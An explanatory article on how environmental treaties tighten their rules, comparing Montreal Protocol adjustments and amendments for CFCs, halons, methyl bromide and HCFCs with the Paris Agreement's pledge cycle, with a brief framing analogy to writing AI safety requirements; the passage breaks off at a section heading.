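# Built-in tightening in environmental treaties: Montreal Protocol adjustments, Paris pledge cycles and AI safety commitments

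## How treaties tighten their own rules

International environmental treaties limit what countries may emit, produce, catch or trade. Governments usually negotiate those limits early, when the science is still uncertain and few substitutes for a harmful product exist, so the first version of a treaty is often too weak. Some treaties therefore include a tightening mechanism, a procedure for making their requirements stricter later. Two well-known examples are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which deals with climate change. People who write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) must also set requirements before they know how dangerous the technology will become or which precautions will work.

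The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of listed chemicals, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It defines production as the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what it uses as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so it measures supply to a country's market, not leaks into the air. The limits apply to each country's total for a group of chemicals, calculated by multiplying the tonnage of each chemical by a factor for the damage it does and adding the results.

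The Paris Agreement is much broader, covering greenhouse gas emissions from the whole economy, including power stations, transport, farming and forests. It aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. It had 195 members in November 2025, according to *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), a review by the US climate policy organisation C2ES. These included the United States, which had given notice of withdrawal that January (Zaelke, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, 2026).

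### Why a treaty is hard to strengthen

A party is a state, or the European Union, that has joined a treaty and must obey it. The usual way to join is ratification, since a signature alone is usually not enough. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. According to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, the interval between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass the laws that the treaty will need.

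An amendment changes a treaty's text and, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, needs the same formalities as the original treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that does not accept the amendment remains under the old text, even in its dealings with countries that have accepted the new one. A government that dislikes a stricter limit can therefore let the amendment pass at the conference and then not ratify it.

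Even willing countries take years to ratify treaties and amendments. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, notes that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, entered into force about seven years after its adoption. A 1995 amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from industrialised to other countries was still not in force in August 2006. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had 188 parties in November 2004, but its 1990 amendment bound 175 of them, its 1992 amendment 164, its 1997 amendment 121 and its 1999 amendment only 84. The newer amendments had had less time to collect ratifications, so the falling numbers reflect delay at least as much as refusal. In the meantime, the parties were working under several versions of one treaty.

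Negotiators can shorten the wait by requiring fewer ratifications. The 1990 amendment needed 20 to take effect instead of the default 38. A lower threshold brings the new rule into force sooner, but only for the countries that ratify it.

According to what political scientists call the "law of the least ambitious program", states can agree only on what the least enthusiastic of them will accept. The law comes from Arild Underdal's work on fisheries. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, explain that it rests on three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, states act on the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses. If three states would accept cuts of up to 50, 30 and 10 per cent, the common rule will be 10 per cent, because the most reluctant state will refuse anything higher.

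Underdal later narrowed the claim to states whose participation is indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took effect although the United States had rejected it. Payments, arguments or political pressure can also win over a reluctant state. The argument also depends on everyone having to consent. In the late 1980s, European Community talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity. A switch to majority voting, along with other factors, made an ambitious standard possible. However, rules that don't require everyone's consent are less common in practice than on paper. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules and 79 per cent of the rules that parties actually used.

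The same inertia can also protect a rule once it exists. If lifting the rule takes as much agreement as adopting it did, its strongest supporters can veto the change. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the treaty on trade in endangered species. Banning trade in a species takes a two-thirds majority, and so does lifting the ban, so just over a third of the votes can keep it in place. A tightening mechanism has a better chance if it can make this inertia favor the stricter rule.

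### Amendments and adjustments

Treaty drafters commonly avoid the need for ratification with an opt-out procedure, which they use mostly for technical annexes. The parties adopt a change by majority, and after a set period, often 90 days, it binds every party that has not objected. Slow parliaments therefore don't hold up the change, though an unwilling government can still escape it by objecting in writing. Under the Whaling Convention of 1946, an objection from one member also gives the others more time to object, so that no country is bound while a competitor stays free.

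The Montreal Protocol has a stronger procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on substances already on the treaty's lists. An adjustment binds all parties without ratification, and none can opt out. As Gehring notes, it would bind even a country that had voted against it, though adopting one requires a demanding majority. Bringing a new chemical under control still requires an amendment.

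Adjustments take effect much faster than amendments. The parties agreed a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect for every party eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The 1999 amendment still bound fewer than half of the parties after almost five years.

Gehring doubted that the model would spread. By 2007 he knew of no other treaty that had copied it, and he suggested that it might have gone too far for most governments. The parties had never used its full force, having adopted every adjustment up to then by consensus. He explained that they had accepted the procedure because they knew the chemicals well and negotiators could already foresee a complete phase-out. Handing over the decision therefore carried little political risk, much less than it would for states that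 did not know where their rules were heading.

### Three kinds of mechanism

Tightening mechanisms differ in who decides how strict the rule will be, and when. Under a fixed schedule, the parties agree at the start on a list of dated reductions, which apply unless the parties later change them. The Montreal Protocol's controls on HFCs, which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate, work this way. For most Article 5 parties, the developing countries that the protocol gives later deadlines, the limit is 100 per cent of a baseline from 2024, 90 per cent from 2029, 70 per cent from 2035, 50 per cent from 2040 and 20 per cent from 2045. A country that wants relief has to persuade the others to grant it, and if they don't agree, the next reduction takes effect without a new vote. However, the negotiators have to guess, decades ahead, what will be necessary and affordable.

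A treaty can let its parties wait until they know more and then tighten the rules by a collective decision that binds everyone. The main example is the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. The parties can use it when the damage turns out worse than they expected or when a substitute comes onto the market, but each adjustment needs a coalition to support it. This mechanism combines easily with a schedule set in advance. The Protocol's HFC schedule, for example, applies by default, and the parties can adjust it later to make the cuts steeper.

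Under the Paris Agreement's pledge cycle, each party submits a new climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. Between rounds, a review called the global stocktake assesses the parties' collective progress. No state can impose a stricter target on another, so a reluctant country has little reason to stay out. It also can't weaken the other parties' targets, because they don't have to agree on a shared one. But it can pledge very little itself. The cycle produces stronger targets only if governments choose to offer more after seeing what others have pledged.

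Neither treaty tightens its rules automatically. Since 1990 the Montreal Protocol has required its parties to assess the controls at least every four years, and to convene panels of scientific, technical and economic experts at least a year before each assessment. After that, the parties "may decide" to adjust the limits, but they don't have to. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, five of them in the first decade. The parties adopted no adjustments between the 1999 and 2007 meetings, or between those in 2007 and 2018, although reviews kept falling due.

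The reviews may still matter a good deal. Gehring argues that a government finds it hard to ignore evidence from a panel it helped to appoint. Once the experts have established that a substitute exists, a country can no longer oppose a phase-out by claiming there is none, and has to defend its interest openly. This plausibly explains how a review leads to a decision, but it works best where the main objection was technical, since a country that opposes a limit because of its cost can accept every finding and still refuse.

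The Paris Agreement sets a schedule for the pledges themselves but does not fix how strong they must be. Each pledge should go beyond the country's previous one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", but each country judges for itself whether it has met that standard. The stocktake, first held from 2021 to 2023, measures the collective gap but does not divide it among the parties.

### Four questions for judging a mechanism

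A procedure can run on time for decades and change very little. To find out whether it delivered anything, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

1. Did the requirement become stricter for the same party and the same date?
2. Did it bind those who would have refused?
3. Did behaviour follow?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

Comparing limits for the same party on the same date excludes some apparent progress. A developing country's HFC limit will fall from 90 to 70 per cent in 2035, but the parties agreed to that step in 2016. The schedule may well be what reduces HFC use, in which case the credit belongs to the original agreement. The parties would be tightening the rule later if they lowered the 2035 figure or brought it forward.

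Pledges are harder to compare, because a new round usually brings a new target year. A country might promise to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030, and later promise 36 per cent by 2035. The second target only extends the straight line from 2005 through the first, and the promise for 2030 has not changed. C2ES describes three rounds of "increasingly ambitious commitments" since the Paris Agreement, which could be true of the headline figures whether or not a given country tightened its path.

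When parties decide by consensus, it is hard to tell whether a rule bound any government against its will. A government that joins a consensus may have agreed all along, or it may have expected to lose a vote and bargained for something in return. The formal power to outvote it could therefore matter even if nobody ever used it. There is also a limit to how tightly any treaty can bind. The Montreal Protocol does not let states exempt themselves from individual provisions when they join, but a party may withdraw on one year's notice after four years under the protocol's first CFC limits.

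The Montreal Protocol provides better data on countries' behaviour than the Paris Agreement does. Its parties report their production, imports and exports every year, and the limits apply to these same quantities, so checking compliance is mostly arithmetic if the national figures are honest. The check must also account for exemptions, since the parties can allow continued production for uses they agree are essential. Parties to the Paris Agreement report on their progress every two years. According to C2ES, they must pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving their pledges. A country that tries but misses its pledge has not clearly broken this rule, so a strong pledge is weak evidence of lower emissions until the emissions figures are available.

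The last question is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the mechanism. On Gehring's account of why governments accepted adjustments to the ozone treaty, if they could already see the phase-out coming, a stricter limit may have recorded a change that industry was already making. It may equally have brought that change forward by years, or extended it to countries where no firm had planned it. The climate case has the same problem on a larger scale. C2ES reports that projected warming by the end of the century has fallen from 3.7–4.8°C to 2.6–2.8°C since 2015, and holds that the world would be worse off without the Paris Agreement. But solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper over that decade, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from the agreement's. Better evidence comes from what governments and firms were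 planning just before a decision, and from comparing countries that a new rule covered with similar ones that it did not.

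## CFCs and halons: the adjustment procedure and its first uses, 1987–1992

The parties to the Montreal Protocol first adjusted its limits in London in June 1990, eighteen months after the treaty entered into force, and adjusted them again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption from mid-1998 and to hold their consumption of halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, at its 1986 level. After the two adjustments, these countries had to stop consuming halons from 1994 and CFCs from 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

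### The procedure step by step

Article 2(9) of the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets the parties adjust its controls, but only on the basis of the expert assessments that Article 6 requires. The parties choose the expert panels' members and decide what the panels examine, and the panels then have a year to report. The parties can change the size or date of a reduction, or correct a chemical's damage factor. A higher factor raises a country's calculated total even if its factories change nothing.

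The treaty's secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties can still change the wording and the numbers at the last moment. The *Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustment and Amendment* (1992), which the United Nations Environment Programme issued two days before the Copenhagen meeting opened, still had the interim limit for CFCs in square brackets, the usual mark for text that negotiators have not settled.

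At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Countries that together used more than half could therefore block any change, however few they were. Developing countries could supply many votes but almost none of the required consumption, because they used little of these chemicals.

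The London meeting replaced the consumption test with a double majority. Under the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the two-thirds majority must include a majority of the Article 5 developing countries and a majority of all the others. Either group can therefore block a proposal, but no single country has a veto. If 80 developing and 40 industrialised countries vote, for example, a proposal needs 80 votes, including at least 41 from developing countries and 21 from industrialised ones.

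The new voting rule was part of an amendment, so it applied only to countries that ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the old and new rules side by side for this reason. A contested vote in Copenhagen could have raised the question of which rule applied, but the parties did not need to vote. Gehring found that they adopted every adjustment by consensus, both at these two meetings and at the three others in the 1990s. No vote is known on the two later sets of adjustments, in 2007 and 2018.

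After the parties agree on an adjustment, the depositary, the United Nations official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies every party. The adjustment enters into force six months after that notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. Because the six months run from the notice, the wait after the decision is somewhat longer. The London adjustments of 29 June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. Those agreed in Copenhagen on 25 November 1992 took almost ten months, entering into force on 22 September 1993.

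Adding new chemicals to the treaty still requires an amendment under Article 2(10), and so does changing its other provisions, including the voting rule. Article 2(11) allows any party to adopt national measures stricter than the common limits.

### From a partial cut to a ban

The 1987 limits covered five CFCs and three halons. An industrialised country had to keep its CFC consumption to no more than its 1986 level from July 1989, 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The only limit on halons was a freeze from January 1992. The same percentages applied to production, with an extra allowance of 10 or 15 per cent, mainly for supplying developing countries. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay all these steps by ten years.

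The drafters made the last CFC step, a cut to 50 per cent, unusually hard to stop. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, voted against it. Tightening the limits also required two-thirds of the parties, but they had to represent only half of total consumption. If governments disagreed about the evidence in the 1990s, the cut would still go ahead.

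The parties twice replaced the 50 per cent cut with stricter requirements, so nobody had to defend it. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991), the British government's official print, gives the London figures, and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) gives the Copenhagen figures.

| Rules | CFC consumption, as a share of 1986 | Halon consumption, as a share of 1986 |
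|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 100% until the end of 1994, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 100% from 1992, 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% until the end of 1993, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 100% from 1992, zero from 1994 |

The London text also sets a limit of 150 per cent for CFCs over the eighteen months from July 1991 to December 1992, so the annual rate stays at 100 per cent. The parties needed one long period because they were moving their accounts from years that began in July to calendar years.

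#### The evidence behind London

When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists only suspected that CFCs caused the hole that opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (1992) recounts how quickly this changed. Within a month, two research expeditions had found a strong correlation between ozone loss and chlorine monoxide, a gas that forms when CFCs break down. In March 1988 the NASA-sponsored Ozone Trends Panel reported losses far from Antarctica as well: between 1969 and 1986 the layer had thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent over latitudes that include much of the United States, Western Europe, China and Japan, and by more than 6 per cent in winter over Alaska and Scandinavia.

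Projections of chlorine in the atmosphere probably mattered even more for the treaty, because they showed what the 1987 limits would achieve. The concentration was then about 3 parts per billion, and scientists thought it had to fall to 2 for the Antarctic hole to disappear. Talbot reports that even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, it would rise to 9 parts per billion by 2050 and 12 by 2100. The most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 75 to 185 years, so a country that halves its emissions is still adding to the stock. Only a phase-out could bring the level down, and governments turned to arguing about its timing.

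At the London meeting, many industrialised countries wanted to end CFC consumption by 1997, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). They reported that their national programmes were already well ahead of the treaty's dates, and some credited cooperation from their industries. Thirteen governments, including those of Australia, Canada, West Germany and Sweden, signed a separate declaration that they would phase out CFCs no later than 1997. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union attended the meeting but did not sign the declaration.

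The parties settled on 2000. The European Commission's representative said it had "reluctantly accepted" a schedule that protected the ozone layer less than the Community thought necessary. The governments that gave way in London were therefore those that wanted a stricter schedule, as the law of the least ambitious program predicts for a decision by consensus. But in three years the least ambitious position had itself moved from a 50 per cent cut to a complete ban. The new evidence very likely explains much of that change. The adjustment procedure cannot explain it, but did let the parties turn it into a binding rule within months.

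In London the parties also agreed when they would next consider faster cuts. Article 6 only requires an assessment, but the new CFC article committed them to review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". The Commission referred to this review when it accepted the weaker dates. Governments that had failed to win faster cuts in 1990 therefore knew when they could argue for them again, and that the review's stated objective supported their position.

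#### The evidence behind Copenhagen

In the summer of 1992, representatives of 56 countries met in Geneva to consider an assessment by more than 100 scientists from 28 countries. UNEP's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row* (1992) reports that ozone loss had now reached northern Europe and parts of North America, Australia and New Zealand, and that the delegates largely agreed to bring the CFC phase-out forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. In Copenhagen that November, the scientist Robert Watson warned the parties that depletion was "significantly more serious" than at their 1990 meeting, according to Nielson's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992). Nielson thought such data led the delegates to adopt a faster timetable despite stalling by some industrialised countries.

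The parties adopted the Geneva date for CFCs and brought the end of halons forward by six years. They also loosened the CFC ban by adding an exemption for essential uses, which the London terms had allowed for halons but not for CFCs. Under the Copenhagen text, the parties can permit whatever CFC production or consumption they agree is essential after 1996. A government with a few uses it could not replace therefore no longer had to oppose the earlier date for everything else, but it did have to persuade the other parties that those uses were essential.

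For some countries the new date changed little. Miro and Cox note in *Montreal Protocol revised in Copenhagen* that it brought the treaty into line with a deadline President George Bush had already set for the United States. This deadline and the national programmes that delegates described in London suggest that several large consumers tightened their own rules before the treaty's. But plans that delegates describe at a conference are weak evidence of what their countries would have done without a treaty, and the delegates had reason to expect that the treaty would tighten. The adjustments could have made more difference to industrialised countries that had set no such date, because they were bound too. This may also have reassured the countries that moved first that their competitors would face the same limit.

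### What the adjustments took away from one country

CFCs stay in the air so long that a country's total consumption over the years matters more than its consumption in any one year. Environmental groups at the London meeting based their arguments on such totals. One group of observers calculated that UNEP's proposals would allow about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC production worldwide before the phase-out was complete, and the European Community's about 2 million. Another put the figure for the proposed changes at about 17 million. The estimates plainly rested on different assumptions, but a similar calculation is easy to do for a single country.

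The table shows the most CFCs that an industrialised country could consume in each calendar year under each version of the rules if it had consumed 100 units in 1986. It starts in 1990, the first full year of the freeze. The 1987 limits ran from July to June, so the figures for 1993 and 1998 assume even consumption over the year. In 1993, for example, the country could use 50 units in the first half, under the old annual limit of 100, and 40 in the second, under the new limit of 80. The figures exclude exemptions for essential uses.

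| Year | 1987 rules | London rules | Copenhagen rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1991 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1992 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **875** | **645** | **450** |

The London adjustment reduced the country's allowance by 230 units and the Copenhagen adjustment by another 195. Together they removed 425 of the original 875 units, or 49 per cent. The saving keeps growing after 2000 because the 1987 rules would have kept allowing 50 units every year. By 2010 that would have added 500 units, more than the two adjustments saved in the 1990s.

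The table also shows that the London adjustments loosened the limits for the eighteen months before 1995. They deleted the cut to 80 per cent due in July 1993 and set no replacement until 1995, so the country could have consumed 30 units more in 1993 and 1994 than the original treaty allowed. From 1995 to 2000, it could have consumed 260 fewer. Copenhagen removed 20 of the 30 extra units by imposing a 75 per cent cut from the start of 1994, leaving the 10 for the second half of 1993. The London adjustments therefore meet the test of a stricter limit for the same party and the same date only from 1995 onward.

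For halons the change was proportionally larger, because the original treaty had only frozen them. Under the 1987 rules, a country that consumed 100 units in 1986 could have consumed a total of 900 between 1992 and 2000. The London adjustment lowered this total to 550, and the Copenhagen adjustment lowered it to 200, 78 per cent below the 1987 limit.

All these figures are ceilings. A lower ceiling did not reduce a country's consumption unless the ceiling fell below what the country was already using. The 425 units therefore measure how much stricter the rule became, and the adjustments may have reduced actual CFC use by much less.

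The adjustments bound developing countries from the same day as other parties, but the treaty let them comply ten years later. The Copenhagen draft also contained a bracketed clause that would have spared them any tightening beyond that agreed in London until the parties had completed a review of developing countries' situation, due by 1995.

### Chemicals that needed an amendment

By 1990 the parties knew that controlling five CFCs and three halons was not enough. Talbot reports that two widely used solvents outside the treaty, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, also destroyed ozone. Methyl chloroform alone accounted for about 15 per cent of the chlorine in the atmosphere. It breaks down much faster than CFCs, so ending its use would lower chlorine levels sooner. A UNEP evaluation found that safe alternatives could replace it in 90 to 95 per cent of its applications.

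The scientific case for acting on these chemicals was thus strong, and the parties agreed on controls at the same London meeting. But these controls required an amendment, which set a phase-out by 2000 for carbon tetrachloride and the remaining fully halogenated CFCs, and by 2005 for methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen the parties adopted a second amendment, which added methyl bromide, HCFCs and other substances. At each meeting, the same governments adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day.

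| Decision | Adopted | Entered into force | Wait | Bound at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months | all parties |
| London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 months | parties that had ratified it |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months | all parties |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | almost 19 months | parties that had ratified it |

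The waiting times understate the difference, because an amendment enters into force once twenty parties have ratified it, even though others may not have. Canada accepted the London Amendment within a week, but the Council of the European Communities took until December 1991 (*Council Decision of 12 December 1991*, 1991). Hansard (1992), the British parliamentary record, lists only 15 countries that had ratified by February 1992. By the end of July 1993, more than three years after the London meeting, 65 had ratified.

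States ratified the Copenhagen Amendment even more slowly. According to the register entry for the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, only nine had done so on the day the Copenhagen adjustments took effect for all parties. They included Norway, Sweden, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, but none of the largest economies. The United States ratified it in March 1994, the European Union in November 1995, China and India in 2003, Russia in 2005 and Nepal in 2012.

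The two procedures also work in sequence. Once an amendment has added a chemical to the treaty's list, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment. In Copenhagen they did this for all the chemicals they had added in London. They moved the end date for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996, and those for carbon tetrachloride and the additional CFCs from 2000 to 1996. They could do so because the London Amendment had entered into force that August, three and a half months before they met.

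These faster dates applied only to parties that had ratified the London Amendment. A country that had not ratified it was not bound by the original limits on the added chemicals or by any later adjustment to them, though it was still bound by the same meeting's decision on the first five CFCs. This exemption ended only as the remaining countries ratified. *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention* (2014) records that every party had ratified both amendments by November 2014, 24 years after London.

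## Methyl bromide and HCFCs: later adjustments and their exemptions, 1992–2018

The parties to the Montreal Protocol added methyl bromide and HCFCs to the treaty in Copenhagen in 1992, when many users had no good substitute for either. Methyl bromide is a pesticide gas that growers inject into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries. Makers of air conditioners, refrigerators and foams had adopted HCFCs as substitutes for CFCs because HCFCs damage the ozone layer much less. The parties started with loose limits on both and tightened them by adjustment over the next fifteen years.

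The Copenhagen Amendment set limits for industrialised countries only. It left the parties to set developing countries' limits by 1996, through the adjustment procedure. A developing country that ratified the amendment therefore accepted limits the parties had not yet set.

### From a freeze to a ban on methyl bromide

The 1992 rule froze industrialised countries' consumption of methyl bromide at its 1991 level from 1995 and set no later cuts or end date. In Vienna in 1995 the parties agreed to end consumption in 2010, and in Montreal in 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005. The later limits in the table come from *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* and the corresponding texts of 1997 and 1999.

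| Rules | Industrialised countries, as a share of 1991 consumption | Article 5 developing countries, as a share of average consumption in 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% from 1995 | no limit |
| Vienna, 1995 | 100% from 1995, 75% from 2001, 50% from 2005, zero from 2010 | 100% from 2002 |
| Montreal, 1997 | 100% from 1995, 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003, zero from 2005 | 100% from 2002, 80% from 2005, zero from 2015 |
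| Beijing, 1999 | no change | no change |

The Copenhagen freeze would have allowed an industrialised country that consumed 100 units of methyl bromide in 1991 to consume 1,100 units from 1999 to 2009. The Vienna schedule cut that total to 750, and the Montreal schedule cut it to 310. Developing countries went from no limit to a ban with a set date in two meetings held 21 months apart.

The parties also lowered methyl bromide's damage factor in Vienna, from 0.7 to 0.6. This did not make the limits any stricter or looser, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, so the new factor reduced each country's baseline and its later consumption figures by the same proportion.

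The Beijing adjustment set end dates for the extra production that industrialised countries were allowed for supplying developing countries. The allowance for methyl bromide fell to 80 per cent of its 1995–98 average in 2005 and to zero in 2015, when developing countries' own ban began. The allowance for the main CFCs fell in steps from 2003 and ended in 2010.

Developing countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 2010. The parties set this date in Vienna, after a review of developing countries' situation required by the treaty. They kept these countries on the 1990 London schedule with a ten-year delay, rather than applying the faster Copenhagen schedule, which would have ended consumption in 2006 with the same delay. In 1997 they added separate baselines for developing countries' production.

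### Critical-use exemptions

The 1995 text let the parties permit some methyl bromide after the ban for "critical agricultural uses". When they moved the ban to 2005, they dropped the word "agricultural". They also agreed that a use could qualify only if the user had taken all technically and economically feasible steps to reduce it and existing stocks could not supply it.

Each exemption needs the other parties' agreement. In the United States, growers apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the government nominates uses and amounts, and the parties decide on them. EPA then writes a rule to allow the production. Each round can take up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

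*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, gives the most detailed account of the first round. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses in 2005. The parties deadlocked over the requests in November 2003, so they called an extraordinary meeting for the following March. There they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported and the rest had to come from stocks. According to Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, the March meeting approved more than 12,500 tonnes in all for 2005, and the parties added to this before the end of 2004.

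The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) reports the totals over two decades. The panel's methyl bromide committee reviews every request. The table shows selected years, and the approved figure for 2025 comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) |
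|---|---:|---:|
| 2005 | about 18,700 | about 16,050 |
| 2006 | about 15,600 | about 13,400 |
| 2007 | about 10,700 | 9,161 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Industrialised countries consumed about 56,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year. The exemptions for 2005 came to roughly 29 per cent of that amount, compared with a limit of 30 per cent in the two years before the ban. So in its first year the ban barely lowered the total these countries were allowed to use, although they now had to justify each use and draw some of the gas from stocks.

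From 2005 to 2009 the parties approved exemptions for about 51,000 tonnes of methyl bromide. The Vienna schedule would have allowed about 140,000 tonnes in those five years, so the exemptions offset a little over a third of the reduction from the earlier ban. They offset about a fifth of the total reduction agreed in 1997, which also included steeper cuts from 1999 to 2004. Actual use may have been lower than the amounts approved.

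The exemptions lasted for twenty years but shrank quickly, to less than a quarter of the 2005 amount by 2010. The total rose again in 2015 because developing countries reached their deadline and began to apply. By then many American users had found alternatives, and EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names golf courses, turf, tobacco, ginger, cocoa beans and pistachios among the uses that no longer had exemptions. Canada was the last applicant, for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, and it promised not to apply again for 2026. The yearly review probably helped reduce the exemptions, because growers had to show that no feasible alternative existed, and the expert committee could recommend less than a government had requested. But the parties approved about 85 per cent of the tonnage requested between 2005 and 2014.

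These figures leave out two other sources of methyl bromide. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that some growers may have used old stocks instead of applying for an exemption, and thinks that unreported stocks may still amount to about 1,000 tonnes. Treatments against pests in traded goods, known as quarantine and pre-shipment uses, have been outside the limits since 1992, and none of the adjustments covered them. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). That is half the total critical-use exemptions for 2005.

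### HCFCs and the 2007 acceleration

The Copenhagen Amendment capped each industrialised country's HCFC consumption from 1996 at its 1989 level plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, with both weighted by ozone damage. The CFC-based addition left room for HCFCs to replace some of the CFCs. In Vienna in 1995 the parties cut the 3.1 per cent to 2.8. A country that had consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 of HCFCs in 1989 would have seen its cap fall from 5,100 to 4,800 tonnes, or about 6 per cent.

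The parties made much larger changes in September 2007, which the Ozone Secretariat sets out in *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007).

| Rules | Industrialised countries, as a share of the cap | Article 5 developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% from 1996, 65% from 2004, 35% from 2010, 10% from 2015, 0.5% from 2020, zero from 2030 | no limit |
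| Vienna, 1995 | same percentages of a lower cap, with the last 0.5% only for servicing existing cooling equipment | frozen at the 2015 level from 2016, zero from 2040 |
| Montreal, 2007 | 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020, except 0.5% for servicing until 2030 | frozen at the 2009–10 average from 2013, then 90% of it from 2015, 65% from 2020, 32.5% from 2025, and zero from 2030, except an average of 2.5% for servicing until 2040 |

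The servicing allowances let owners keep equipment running, such as air conditioners, that was already in place when the ban on the chemical inside it began. Developing countries' allowance is an average over ten years, so a country may use more than 2.5 per cent in one year if it uses less in another.

The new end date of 2020 changed little for industrialised countries. The old rules already restricted them to 0.5 per cent for servicing from 2020, and the new rules kept that limit until 2030. *HCFC Refrigerant Phaseout Gets Fine Tuning* (2007), in the trade magazine ACHR News, told American readers that the final date for HCFC-123, a refrigerant used in large chillers, was still 2030. The limit on industrialised countries' consumption became stricter only for 2010 to 2014, when it fell from 35 to 25 per cent of the cap. However, the parties also applied the same steps to production, which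 until then had only been frozen.

Developing countries accepted far more tightening. If a country had consumed 100 units of HCFCs in 2015, the same as its 2009–10 average, the old rules would have allowed it a total of 2,400 units from 2016 to 2039. The new rules allow 872.5, which is 64 per cent less. EPA's *Montreal Adjustment* estimated that the change would reduce developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58 per cent.

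#### Why the parties agreed

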